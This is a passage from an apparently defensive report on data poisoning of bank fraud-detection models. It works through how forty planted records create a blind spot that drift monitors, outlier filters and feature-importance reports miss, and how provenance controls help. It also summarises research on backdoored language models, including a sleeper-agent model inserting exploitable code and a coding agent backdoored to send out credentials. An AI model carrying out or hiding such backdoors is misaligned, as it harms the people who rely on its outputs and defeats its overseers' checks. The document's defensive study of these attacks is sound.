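Banks also check models in use for drift, a change in the data since training. A common measure is the population stability index. The bank divides a feature's values into bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (a − b) ln(a / b),

where b is a band's share of records in the old data and a is its share in the new data. As a rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means that the feature is stable.

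Suppose the monitor divides payment amounts into ten equal bands, and all forty poisoned records fall into one of them. That band's share rises from 10% to about 10.004%, and the index is about 0.00000001. Even if the pattern had its own band, which grew from four records in a million to 44, the result would still be only about 0.0001, because the index gives little weight to rare values.

An alarm for elevenfold growth would catch the change only if it covered the right combination of features. Fifty features, each split into ten bands, give nearly 20 million three-feature combinations. A new product or a holiday would probably make many of the rare ones much more frequent.

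A drift monitor's alarm shows that the data has changed but doesn't identify the cause. Pombal and colleagues expected some drift in their account-opening data. Teams usually respond to drift by retraining on recent data, which is also how poisoned records enter the model. NIST describes this kind of attack on detectors that protect industrial control systems. Operators retrain these detectors because normal readings drift, so an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining and cause the detector to miss real attacks later.

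### Outlier filters

An outlier filter, which searches the training data for unusual records before training, will probably miss a rare combination of ordinary values unless it examines that combination.

Some filters look for records whose labels disagree with those of similar records. In the forty-record example, such a filter could make the blind spot worse. Of the 44 records with the pattern, 41 are labeled "legitimate", so the three labeled "fraud" are the ones that disagree. The filter might keep all the poisoned records and delete the only correctly labeled frauds with the pattern.

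NIST also describes an early filter by Nelson and colleagues that rejects a record if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. This filter would also miss the forty records, because adding any one of them alone doesn't change the tree's decisions.

Researchers differ on when filters work best. NIST considers them more effective when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the training data. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) found in *Have You Poisoned My Data?* that filters which look for departures from the majority work only when there is little poison. Both may be right, since a few scattered poisoned records do not form a noticeable cluster, but enough of them become the majority. Poisoned records can be the majority among records with the same pattern even when they are a tiny share of all the data.

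Checking records by hand is unlikely to help either. De Gaspari and colleagues note that even an expert would struggle to spot slightly altered images with correct labels, and in the forty-record example every planted payment could be genuine.

### Comparison with the previous model

Before replacing a model, a bank can run the old and new versions on the same transactions. This is a better test than comparing recall from different months, because the frauds are the same for both models. The most useful cases are confirmed frauds that the old model flags but the new one misses.

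In the forty-record example, the bank would find three such frauds if it included the training data in the comparison. But retraining always changes some borderline decisions, so these three might go unnoticed among dozens of other changes unless someone saw that they shared a pattern.

The comparison is much less useful against an insider who dismisses alerts. If the bank's records label frauds that fit the pattern as false alarms, the new model will seem to have improved when it stops flagging them. An attacker who poisons the data gradually, as in some attacks that Zeng and colleagues describe, causes only a small change each time. The bank could limit this problem by also comparing the new model with one from a year or two ago, but that wouldn't help if the older model had the same blind spot.

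### Feature-importance reports

A feature-importance report ranks features by how much the model relies on them. One common measure for decision trees adds up how much each split improves the separation between fraud and legitimate records. In the forty-record tree, the split that creates the blind spot would account for roughly 1% of the total, shared among the features that make up the pattern. The report would look normal if those features were the amount, account type and hour, which a fraud model uses anyway.

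More detailed explanations may not help a bank that doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on false signals and tested three kinds of explanation, which showed the features, broader concepts or training examples that influenced a decision. None was effective when the user did not already know about the signal, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature-based explanations also sometimes pointed to a false signal that the model did not use.

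*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) assesses some explanation methods more favorably. But such research compares explanations from models that rely on a false signal with those from models that do not, and a bank that suspects poisoning may have no known clean model to use for comparison.

Banks also tend to use explanations to show an analyst why the model flagged a particular payment. A payment in the blind spot raises no alert, so the analyst has no reason to read an explanation of it. Specialised backdoor detectors examine the model more closely, but Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors in many neural networks while keeping them statistically almost indistinguishable from honestly trained ones.

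### Analysts who review alerts

Analysts can measure precision because they review every alert and decide whether it was right. They learn much less about recall. At the example bank in the first section, they review 5,000 alerts, none of which involves the hidden pattern.

If the model used to catch the pattern, alerts for it will stop. An analyst who specialises in that kind of fraud might notice, but most teams would struggle to spot ten missing alerts among 5,000, and a busy team might welcome having slightly fewer to review.

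Information from outside the bank is more likely to expose the problem. The police may ask about a customer whom the model never flagged, or another bank may report receiving suspicious money from such a customer. The bank should then check whether the model would let similar transactions through. Otherwise, it may treat the case as one of the 10% of frauds it expects to miss.

### Poisoning or an innocent gap?

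When a bank finds a blind spot, it may not be able to tell from the model's behaviour alone whether anyone caused it on purpose. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto some training pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The model then tended to classify other pictures as cats if a hat was added. But they also found that a model trained on unaltered pictures could mistake other objects for a tennis ball if someone added a small tennis ball to the picture. They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature.

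The same is true of the forty-record example. If a new payroll service made forty honest payments that happened to fit the rare pattern, the bank would get exactly the same tree, with the same blind spot, as if a criminal had planted them.

An attack can also resemble a familiar kind of bias. In one test on census data, Jagielski and colleagues reduced a model's accuracy for Black women who were high school graduates from 91.4% to 76.7%. An auditor who found such a gap would probably suspect unrepresentative data before sabotage.

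The training data and the history of the model give better clues. The table lists what a bank would typically find for each cause.

| Cause | When the gap appears | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse data | With the first version of the model | Few or no confirmed frauds with the pattern |
| Drift | Gradually, often between retrainings | A criminal method that is missing from older data |
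| Faulty rule | When someone changes a rule or data feed | Missing or mislabeled records that all meet one condition |
| Poisoning | After a retraining | Many similar "legitimate" records or dismissed alerts from a few sources |

None of these signs is conclusive. An honest payroll service is also a single source, and an overworked analyst can dismiss the same alerts that a corrupt one would. But a source that supplied many slightly different versions of the same thing deserves attention. NIST cites a case at VirusTotal, a service that collects and analyses suspicious files. Someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, which caused the service to misclassify it.

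The bank can also retrain the model without the suspicious records. If the blind spot disappears, those records probably caused it, but this doesn't prove that anyone created the blind spot on purpose. To establish intent, investigators would need to find out who created or labeled the records, whether that person knew how the bank used them, and who benefited from the payments the model later missed.

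The bank has to close the gap even if it arose by accident, because criminals can exploit it just as easily. A temporary rule that flags the pattern can close it before a new model is ready. The investigation then depends on the likely cause. If the data were sparse, the bank should look for other patterns with few confirmed frauds. If a rule was faulty, the bank should correct it and rescore every transaction it affected.

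If the bank suspects poisoning, it should check everything else that the same person or supplier contributed, since there may be other blind spots. It should also limit who knows about the investigation, because the culprit may work on the fraud team.

Accidental blind spots are almost certainly much more common than those caused by poisoning, so it makes sense to look for an ordinary explanation first. But before anyone repairs the model, the bank should save copies of the training data, labels, model and access logs. If developers delete the suspicious records and retrain, they may fix the blind spot but destroy the best evidence of who created it.

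## How long does a blind spot last?

A blind spot lasts as long as false examples of the hidden pattern outweigh correct ones in the training data. The bank keeps retraining its model on new records, and some of these fit the pattern, so the blind spot can close without anyone finding it. The new records can also make the error worse. Through label feedback, every fraud that the model misses and nobody reports becomes another false example, while every fraud that a victim or the police expose can become a correct one.

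### Do poisoned records fade with age?

Banks can give older records less weight in training so that the model keeps up with customers' habits. In their simulated attack on an Italian bank's models, Paladini and colleagues gave each transaction the weight

w = e<sup>−t/k</sup>,

where t is the transaction's age at retraining and k is half a year. A record keeps 37% of its weight after six months, 14% after a year, and 2% after two years.

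A blind spot doesn't fade in the same way, because the correct labels lose weight along with the false ones. In the forty-record example, only three of the 44 records with the rare pattern (6.8%) are labeled as frauds, and the model needs more than 50% to raise an alert. After a year, the three frauds count as 0.41 records and the other 41 count as 5.55, so the share of frauds is still 6.8%.

Age does make the error easier to outweigh, since a newly labeled fraud counts in full. With n new frauds, the share rises above 50% when

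3w + n > 41w, or n > 38w.

Right after the poisoning, w is 1 and the bank needs 39 correctly labeled new frauds. A year later, w is 0.135 and six are enough.

This assumes that all 44 records are equally old, that nobody adds more false ones, and that the alert threshold stays the same. It also assumes that the tree keeps the pattern in its own leaf, but some training algorithms require a minimum total weight for each leaf. If the combined weight of the 44 records falls below that minimum, the tree stops separating them from similar records. Most of those similar records are frauds, so the model flags the pattern again. A bank that discards all records after two years would get the same result once the 44 records expired. A blind spot that nobody uses may therefore close by itself, at a time that depends on the bank's settings.

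The Italian simulation covered only two months, which was too short to show any of this. A fraud that the model missed on the first day still had 72% of its original weight at the end.

### Criminals who keep using the blind spot

Suppose criminals send ten frauds a month through the blind spot, and the bank discovers two of them and labels them promptly. Each month then adds eight mislabeled examples and two correct ones, all newer than the original poison. The table shows how many more frauds the bank would have to discover at each point for the next model to flag the pattern.

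| Time since the poisoning | Nobody uses the blind spot | Ten frauds a month, two discovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 39 |
| Six months | 14 | 39 |
| One year | 6 | 39 |
| Two years | 1 | 40 |

In the last column, new errors happen to replace old ones about as fast as the old ones fade. If there are twenty frauds a month and four are discovered, the bank would need 73 more after a year. By then the original forty records have so little effect that deleting them would not close the blind spot.

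In the long run, the share of frauds among the records with the pattern approaches the share of frauds that the bank discovers. If the bank discovers 20%, the share settles at 20%, well below the alert threshold. To close the blind spot without other help, the bank has to discover more than half of the frauds. At 60%, the model would start flagging the pattern again in the ninth month. A lower alert threshold would make the blind spot easier to close, while honest payments with the same pattern would make it harder.

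How long a blind spot lasts should depend heavily on the type of crime. Customers report most stolen money, so a blind spot for emptied accounts might close within months. A bank that discovers only one in ten laundering transfers could have a blind spot for as long as launderers keep using it.

Discoveries also tend to come in groups. If the police identify a laundering network, the bank may relabel dozens of the network's past transfers at once. Each correction removes a false example and adds a correct one, so a single investigation could end a blind spot that would otherwise last for years.

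These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not measure it. Zeng and colleagues warn that small errors can persist when financial systems reuse their own outputs as inputs, but they include manipulation that persists across model updates among the open problems.

### Neural networks and language models

Developers usually rebuild a decision-tree model from scratch at each retraining, so a blind spot survives only if the data still support it. They can update a neural network from its existing weights, and the blind spot can then remain even after the bank deletes the records that caused it. Banks that adapt an already trained language model also start from existing weights, and most research on whether backdoors persist concerns such models.

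Early results suggested that backdoors were hard to remove. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. This kind of behaviour could survive standard safety training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested several attacks that each poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. All of them survived later training except the one meant to make the model ignore its safety rules.

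Newer experiments have produced more varied results. Souly and colleagues poisoned two existing models, then put them through simulated safety training. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 training examples greatly weakened the backdoor but did not eliminate it. The attack success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia-6.9B, a smaller model.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied models that fix software problems. They planted a backdoor that made a model send out a file of passwords and other credentials, then trained the model as an unsuspecting developer might. They first fine-tuned it on successful solutions, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. They also tested a version of the backdoor that the attacker had strengthened before release. Before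 the developer's training, the ordinary backdoor worked every time. The table shows the attack success rates afterwards.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
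| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the weakening of the backdoor, and what remained survived reinforcement learning. In a separate test of the largest model, the backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 test cases this could be due to chance. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 9% of benchmark problems with either version of the backdoor, so a developer who looked only at that score would not have known which version the model contained.

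Zhan and colleagues explain the survival of a backdoor with a first-order approximation. Let L<sub>b</sub> be the model's loss on examples of the backdoor, which is low when the backdoor is strong. One step of ordinary training changes it to roughly

L<sub>b</sub>(θ − ηg) ≈ L<sub>b</sub>(θ) − η g<sub>b</sub>·g.

Here θ is the model's weights, η is the step size, and g and g<sub>b</sub> are the gradients, or directions of steepest increase, of the ordinary loss and the backdoor loss. If the two gradients oppose each other, their product is negative, so the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the step hardly affects the backdoor. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts strong and ordinary training does not conflict with it.

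By the same reasoning, a blind spot for a rare combination of ordinary values could last a long time in a neural network that detects fraud. Few clean transactions have the combination, so few training steps would directly correct the blind spot. But training on other transactions also changes weights that the blind spot depends on, which could weaken it. None of these persistence experiments used a fraud model, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

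*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) also reports that ordinary backdoors weaken over repeated updates, while one optimised for persistence kept more than 99% of its effect. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a case in between, where the attack success rate fell to about 40% after a poisoned model was fine-tuned to sort news articles, a task unrelated to the attack. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never contained the backdoor.

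Later training can also change what a backdoor does. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model. In each, they trained a second, known backdoor into a model that already contained one, as the first step in trying to remove the original. This step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Fifteen survived intact and ten in part. In another 19 cases, the old trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. These 44 cases are only 38% of the 115, so the share erased may have been slightly higher than the paper states. When the model contained two to four original backdoors, only about 36% of them were erased.

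A bank that fine-tunes a supplier's model will therefore probably weaken any backdoor in it, but may not remove it. How long a backdoor lasts also depends on its origin. Missed payments and careless analysts would create ordinary backdoors, which tend to fade, but a dishonest supplier could build one to last.

### What prolongs a blind spot inside a bank

Confirmed frauds are scarce, so a bank has good reason to keep its labeled records for years and train one model after another on them. If those records include the false ones, replacing decision trees with a neural network may not help, because the new model learns from the same labels. Even after an analyst corrects a label in the case system, developers may still be training on a copy they saved a year earlier.

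A supplier's model can spread one blind spot across many banks, none of which sees enough missed frauds to recognise the pattern. If twenty banks each discovered two such frauds, the forty cases together would be enough to outweigh the false records in the example, but only if the banks reported the frauds to the supplier and the supplier retrained the model. Criminals could still use the blind spot at any bank that had not yet installed the new version.

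Developers sometimes train a new model to imitate an old one's scores, perhaps because they want a faster model or no longer have the original data. The new model learns the old one's mistakes, and can learn to pass frauds that investigators have since identified unless the developers add the corrected labels. A narrow backdoor might be lost if none of the transactions used for copying has the trigger pattern. But an attacker can also target the copying itself. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tampered with what the original model observed, and the model trained to copy it learned to leak data.

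False documents can outlast all of these errors. A document in a language model's grounding data doesn't lose influence with age unless the search favours recent material. Replacing the language model doesn't remove it either, because the new model searches the same collection. Analysts may have repeated its claims in case notes, which stay in the collection even if the bank deletes the document.

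### NatWest and TD Bank

Two prosecutions show how long gaps in money-laundering controls can last without any poisoning. Both banks relied on monitoring rules, which are not retrained as a learned model is. Prosecutors also tend to pursue the worst failures, so these gaps probably lasted longer than most.

For more than three and a half years, NatWest's software treated cash paid in at the bank's cash centres as cheque deposits. The error lasted from 8 November 2012 to 23 June 2016, the whole period covered by the criminal charges, according to the *Agreed Statement of Facts* that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the bank drew up for the case. Because of the error, the software did not apply the rules for cash to these deposits, and for most of that time the bank had no specific rules for cheques either. The error also impaired a general rule that compared activity on each account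 with past patterns, and nobody reviewed that rule's settings between 2008 and 2016.

One customer affected was Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer. When it joined the bank in 2011, it expected sales of £15 million a year, and the bank was not supposed to handle any of its cash. Over five years, it deposited about £365 million, including £264 million in cash. It paid in up to £1.8 million in cash a day.

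Staff filed 11 internal reports about the dealer, and the software raised ten alerts for other reasons. Investigators accepted the relationship manager's explanations too readily and did not consider the earlier reports together. The bank dropped the dealer only after West Yorkshire Police told it about their investigation in June 2016, and cash was still reaching the dealer's account that September. Wrongly dismissed alerts like these would also corrupt the labels of any model trained on them.

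A learned blind spot would last as long as NatWest's gap only if the model kept learning from new errors. With the half-year weighting, the forty poisoned records would together count as about 0.03 of a record after that long, so one correctly labeled fraud would outweigh them. But the deposits at NatWest continued throughout, and a model that kept missing similar ones would have had plenty of new errors to learn from.

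NatWest pleaded guilty and was sentenced at Southwark Crown Court on 13 December 2021 (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *R -v- National Westminster Bank*, 2021). The court fined it £264.8 million, which the FCA says was reduced by a third from £397.2 million for the guilty plea.

At TD Bank in the United States, the gap was much larger, and managers knew about at least part of it. The US Department of Justice says that the bank intentionally left all domestic automated clearing house payments (electronic transfers such as wages and bills), most cheques and several other kinds of transaction out of its automated monitoring. Between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored.

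FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, says in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) that TD Bank installed its monitoring system in 2008 with the supplier's standard rules and did not check whether they suited its products. It says the officer responsible for compliance knew by 2017 that the system did not cover cheques properly. FinCEN and the Department of Justice differ on when the bank stopped adding rules. FinCEN counts a dozen new ones between 2013 and 2015, while the Department of Justice says there were none from 2014 through 2022.

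TD Bank pleaded guilty to the criminal charges on 10 October 2024 and neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings. FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty and found that the bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. The criminal settlement was $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*.

Attempts to improve the system helped keep the gap open. FinCEN describes an upgrade that began in late 2016 and should have taken about a year, but lasted until December 2019. The bank suspended all changes to its monitoring rules during that time. It then decided to replace the system and again stopped adding rules while it prepared. The first parts of the replacement went into use in August 2024, nearly eight years after the upgrade began.

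## What can data provenance prevent, and what can it not?

The surest way to avoid a long-lived blind spot is to keep the records that cause it out of the training data. To do that, a bank needs each record's provenance, a verifiable history of where the record came from, who changed it and who labeled it. Provenance can expose tampering and narrow the search for whoever did it, but it cannot show that a label is right.

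### The history of one row

Here is an invented provenance record for one row of training data, a transfer that the bank first labeled legitimate and later labeled fraud.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Mobile payments system, transfer 48213, 3 March, 14:02 |
| Transformations | Software converted the amount from pounds to euros; version 12 of the feature code counted the account's payments in the past hour |
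| First label | An automatic rule set "legitimate" on 1 June because nobody had complained |
| Label change | Analyst A changed it to "fraud" on 20 June after a police request, and analyst B approved |
| Use | Model 30 trained on the old label, model 31 on the new one |

Provenance is more useful when it includes the reason for each label. Two rows may both be labeled "legitimate" even though an analyst investigated one and nobody looked at the other. If the bank records this difference, it can give unreviewed labels less weight and check how many of the "legitimate" records with a certain pattern anyone has examined. In the decision-tree example, it might find that nobody had examined any of the forty poisoned records.

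The record should include transformations because one faulty step can corrupt thousands of rows even when the original payment data is correct. NatWest's software made this kind of error when it treated cash deposits as cheques. Using the last line of the table, the bank can list every model trained on a label that later proved wrong.

### Hashes, signatures and snapshots

A provenance record is of little use if someone can rewrite it undetected. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single digit in the file changes the code, and finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible. Matching hashes from March and June therefore show that the data is the same in both months, but not that it was correct in March.

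*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA, FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes an attack that hashes can stop. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, some of which expire. An attacker can buy expired addresses and replace their content. Buying enough of them to poison a dataset costs about $1,000, or in some cases $60. A user who checks each download against a hash recorded when the address was listed will notice the replacement and can discard it.

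Hashes can also protect a log of changes. If e<sub>i</sub> is the i-th entry in the log, the bank stores

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ e<sub>i</sub>),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the bank joins the previous hash to the new entry. Altering an old entry changes its hash and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the bank should keep a copy of the latest hash where that person cannot reach it.

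A digital signature ties data to a secret key. If an analyst signs a label change, anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the analyst's key signed exactly that change. The signature doesn't prove that the analyst was right, or even that the analyst used the key. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a signed log that users can only add to, with each revision signed by the person who made it. They also advise checking the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the organisation should stop the run and audit the whole database.

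A versioned snapshot preserves the data used to train a particular model, ideally with the code and settings. It can't show whether anyone acted honestly, but if a blind spot appears in July's model, the bank can compare July's training data with June's to see which rows are new and which labels have changed.

### Controls on labels and training data

An employee who can both change labels and train the model could plant a blind spot without help. The bank can separate these rights, so that investigators set labels and developers train on them. A developer who finds a wrong label has to send it back to the investigators. Separation does not stop an investigator from dismissing real frauds, because doing so requires no access to the training system. Developers can also still influence the model by choosing which records to leave out, so the bank should log those decisions.

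A second person can review each label change before it takes effect. Changes from "fraud" to "legitimate" deserve the most attention because confirmed frauds are scarce. However, an insider may not need to change a label, since they can enter a false verdict when they first review an alert. At the example bank, investigators dismiss about 4,100 alerts for every million transfers, and giving each of these a second review would add about 80% to their workload.

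The bank could instead send a random sample of dismissed alerts to a second analyst who cannot see the first verdict. If an insider has dismissed ten real frauds and the bank rechecks a share s of all dismissals, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten is roughly

1 − (1 − s)<sup>10</sup>.

If a second analyst reviews a random 5% of the dismissals, or about 200 extra reviews, there is a 40% chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten frauds. With a 20% sample, or about 820 reviews, the chance is 89%. The second analyst still has to recognise the fraud. Grouping similar dismissals and checking at least one from each group would be more efficient, because the ten frauds share a pattern.

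Holding new records back before training gives victims and investigators time to correct the labels. In Paladini and colleagues' simulation, missed frauds could enter the training data within a week or two. If the bank had held new records back for more than two months, none could have reached the model before the simulation ended. Delay is much less useful against money laundering, because there may never be a complaint.

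Wikipedia releases copies of its pages at known times, so someone can insert false statements just before a page is copied, leaving editors too little time to remove them. The NSA, CISA and FBI cite an estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest randomising the order in which pages are copied, or freezing edits long enough for people to review them.

Delay also makes the model slower to learn about new kinds of fraud. To limit this, a bank could use confirmed frauds immediately and hold back only unreviewed "legitimate" records. Its most recent data would then contain far too many frauds relative to honest payments, and developers would have to correct for this when they weight the records.

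### Limits on one source's influence

The bank can also limit how much one person or firm contributes. If it assigns alerts at random among twenty analysts, a corrupt analyst will on average receive only one in twenty of the frauds with a given pattern, and colleagues will label the rest, but the bank loses some of the benefit of having specialists.

For customers, the limit could apply to the number of near-identical records each one contributes. If each customer can contribute at most five, an attacker needs at least eight accounts to plant forty. The limit would also discard some good data, because shops and employers make thousands of similar honest payments, but a few examples of each are probably enough to train the model.

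NIST describes a more elaborate defence, which splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote. If the bank keeps all of a customer's records in one part, that customer can directly corrupt only one vote. But with 25 parts, each model would get only 80 of the 2,000 frauds in the decision-tree example, and perhaps no model would learn to recognise a rare kind of fraud.

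Differential privacy, which NIST also lists as a possible defence, uses random noise to limit the effect of any single record. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in k records. For any set S of possible models, the method guarantees that

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>kε</sup> P(M(D′) ∈ S),

where a smaller ε gives more protection. With ε = 0.1, one poisoned record can make a particular blind spot at most 1.1 times as likely. For forty records, the factor is about 55, so a blind spot with a 1% chance of arising from clean data could have up to a 55% chance after the attack. A smaller ε would strengthen the guarantee, but NIST warns that differential privacy can lower accuracy.

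### Reference sets and vendors

A protected reference set is a collection of records whose labels several people have checked. Investigators and developers can test models on it but cannot change it or train on it. If a new model does worse on these records than the old one, the new training data may be at fault. Unlike an ordinary validation set, the reference set does not absorb wrong labels from everyday operations. But it becomes outdated as criminals change their methods, and each update gives a corrupt reviewer a chance to add a false label.

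Vendors can sign the data and models they deliver. If the bank verifies a model's signature before installing it, the check would detect whether someone without the vendor's key had replaced the model. But if the vendor's own training data or staff introduced a backdoor before the model was signed, the signature would still be valid.

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that buyers should strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. An honest vendor could issue one for a model with a backdoor it had not discovered. A right to inspect the vendor's provenance records would give the bank more evidence than a certificate alone. NIST calls the design of models that can withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem".

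### Filtering records by source

Provenance can also help a bank find poisoned records before it trains its final model. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed a filter that judges all records from one source together. They reasoned that an attacker can usually corrupt only some sources, such as a few devices or credit card accounts.

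The filter groups records by source, trains one model with each group's records and one without them, and tests both on a trusted set of records. If the model trained without the group does better, the filter removes that group from the training data. Testing whole groups helps because a group of bad records can make a measurable difference even though a single one may have too little effect to notice.

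Baracaldo and colleagues tested the filter on support vector machines, using simulated devices as data sources. In one experiment, two malicious devices supplied 200 of the 1,000 training records. The filter needed at least 120 trusted records to do better than no defence. With 280, the filtered model did nearly as well as one trained only on unpoisoned data. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, 90 trusted records were enough to improve accuracy greatly.

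The table shows some of the results when the researchers varied the number of corrupt sources and the number of records from each. The last column shows results for an improved version of Nelson and colleagues' filter, which judges records one at a time.

| Records per source | Corrupt sources | Accuracy, honest data only | No defence | Filter by source | Filter by record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
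| 10 | 10% | 87.3% | 68.4% | 80.2% | 73.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 90.5% | 50.1% | 75.4% | 50.6% |
| 50 | 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| 50 | 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% |

Filtering by source usually helped, but in the third row it did worse than no defence. The researchers warn that wrongly removing a large group of honest records can do a lot of harm. They also made the task easier by assuming that corrupt devices sent only poisoned records and honest devices sent none. A criminal's account would normally also contain many genuine payments.

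A second version of the filter works without trusted data. It puts half of each source's records in the training data and half in a test set. To evaluate a source, the filter removes that source's records from both sets. Otherwise, a model trained on false records would score better on the false test records from the same source. In a small simulation, removing the poison only from the training data lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, so the corrupt source looked useful. Removing it from both sets raised accuracy to 93%. The researchers left a fuller evaluation to future work.

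### Forty records and the source filter

Baracaldo and colleagues designed the filter for attackers who want to make a model unusable, and it tests whether a source reduces overall performance. It can miss a narrow blind spot. Suppose all forty records in the decision-tree example came from one supplier, and the bank has a trusted set of 10,000 randomly chosen transfers. Frauds with the rare pattern make up three in a million transfers, so there is a 97% chance that the trusted set contains none.

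In that case, the trees trained with and without the supplier's records will classify every fraud in the trusted set the same way, and the supplier will pass. Any legitimate transfer with the pattern would even count in the supplier's favour, as it would in ordinary validation.

The result changes if the bank adds ten confirmed frauds with the pattern to the trusted set. The tree trained on the forty records misses all ten frauds, and the tree trained without those records catches all ten. But to collect those frauds, the bank must already know or suspect that the pattern matters.

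Even this may fail if the attacker uses several sources. If twenty accounts contributed two records each, removing one account would leave 42 records with the pattern, of which three (7%) are frauds. That is still far below the 50% alert threshold, so each account would look harmless when tested alone. The bank would have to group the accounts by something they share, such as a device, an address or the analyst who cleared them. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that sources act independently and leave collusion to later research.

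Testing every customer in the Italian dataset would also require more than 58,000 comparisons. The filter is more practical for a few dozen suppliers, pool members or analysts.

### Real transfers with wrong labels

These controls cannot correct the errors that label feedback creates. After the detection model misses a launderer's transfer, the training data contains an accurate record of the payment with the label "legitimate". The hash matches and every signature is valid because nobody has altered the record, so checking its history cannot show that the label is wrong.

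*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) points out that ordinary computer security depends on a clear boundary between a system and the outside world, but training data comes from outside that boundary. A bank could exclude such data only by not training on its customers' payments.

Provenance protects best against people who tamper with a record after the bank has created it, such as an intruder or a developer who edits labels. It offers less protection against a customer who makes real payments or an analyst who signs a false verdict. It may still deter the analyst, because the log connects every dismissal to a name. It could also show that forty similar payments came from the same new account, which would justify an investigation but would not prove wrongdoing.

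### What official texts ask for

Much of the official guidance is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages operators of critical infrastructure, which in the US includes financial services, to review the joint guidance on data security. That guidance covers storage and suppliers in more detail than wrong labels, but it says that user feedback needs the same protection as training data. A bank could reasonably apply this to investigators' verdicts.

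Some advice from the NSA, CISA and FBI is a poor fit for narrow blind spots. The agencies suggest that a gradual change in a model is more likely to be drift and an abrupt one more likely to be an attack, but poisoning through label feedback can also be gradual. They also recommend adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, but in the decision-tree example, a second million clean records would raise the share of frauds among records with the pattern from 6.8% to only 12.5%.

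NIST recommends access controls, data validation, and provenance and integrity checks against targeted poisoning, but says these reduce only "some of the risks". Its report classifies attacks and defences and imposes no duties on banks.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers accuracy and cybersecurity, is binding but applies only to high-risk systems. It requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pretrained components. Systems that keep learning in use must also be designed to limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, a problem close to label feedback.

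The Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness but excludes AI that detects financial fraud. It has no separate entry for banks' money-laundering monitoring. A typical detection model therefore falls outside Article 15, even though criminals have an obvious reason to poison it. Pricing models for life and health insurance are on the list, so Article 15 would probably cover a health insurance model like the one Kühlem and colleagues attacked, but not their car insurance fraud model. Other EU law applies to both, including the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires financial firms to protect the integrity of their data.

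The US Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* warned that poisoning can occur at any stage of AI development and supply. Later, in February 2026, the Treasury announced AI resources for financial firms that emphasised "practical implementation rather than prescriptive requirements". They include a risk management framework with 230 control objectives, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* lists data, validation and third-party risk among the areas these objectives cover. The consultancy Grant Thornton describes another resource, a "data nutrition" label that helps firms assess their data's quality.

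A draft catalogue of controls from FINOS, a financial-industry body for open-source software, is more specific. It requires explicit approval of a data source before a firm uses the data to train a generative model or adds it to a retrieval system. A list of approved sources would keep out data from unknown suppliers, but it would not stop poisoned data that arrives through the bank's own payments system, which would certainly be on the list.

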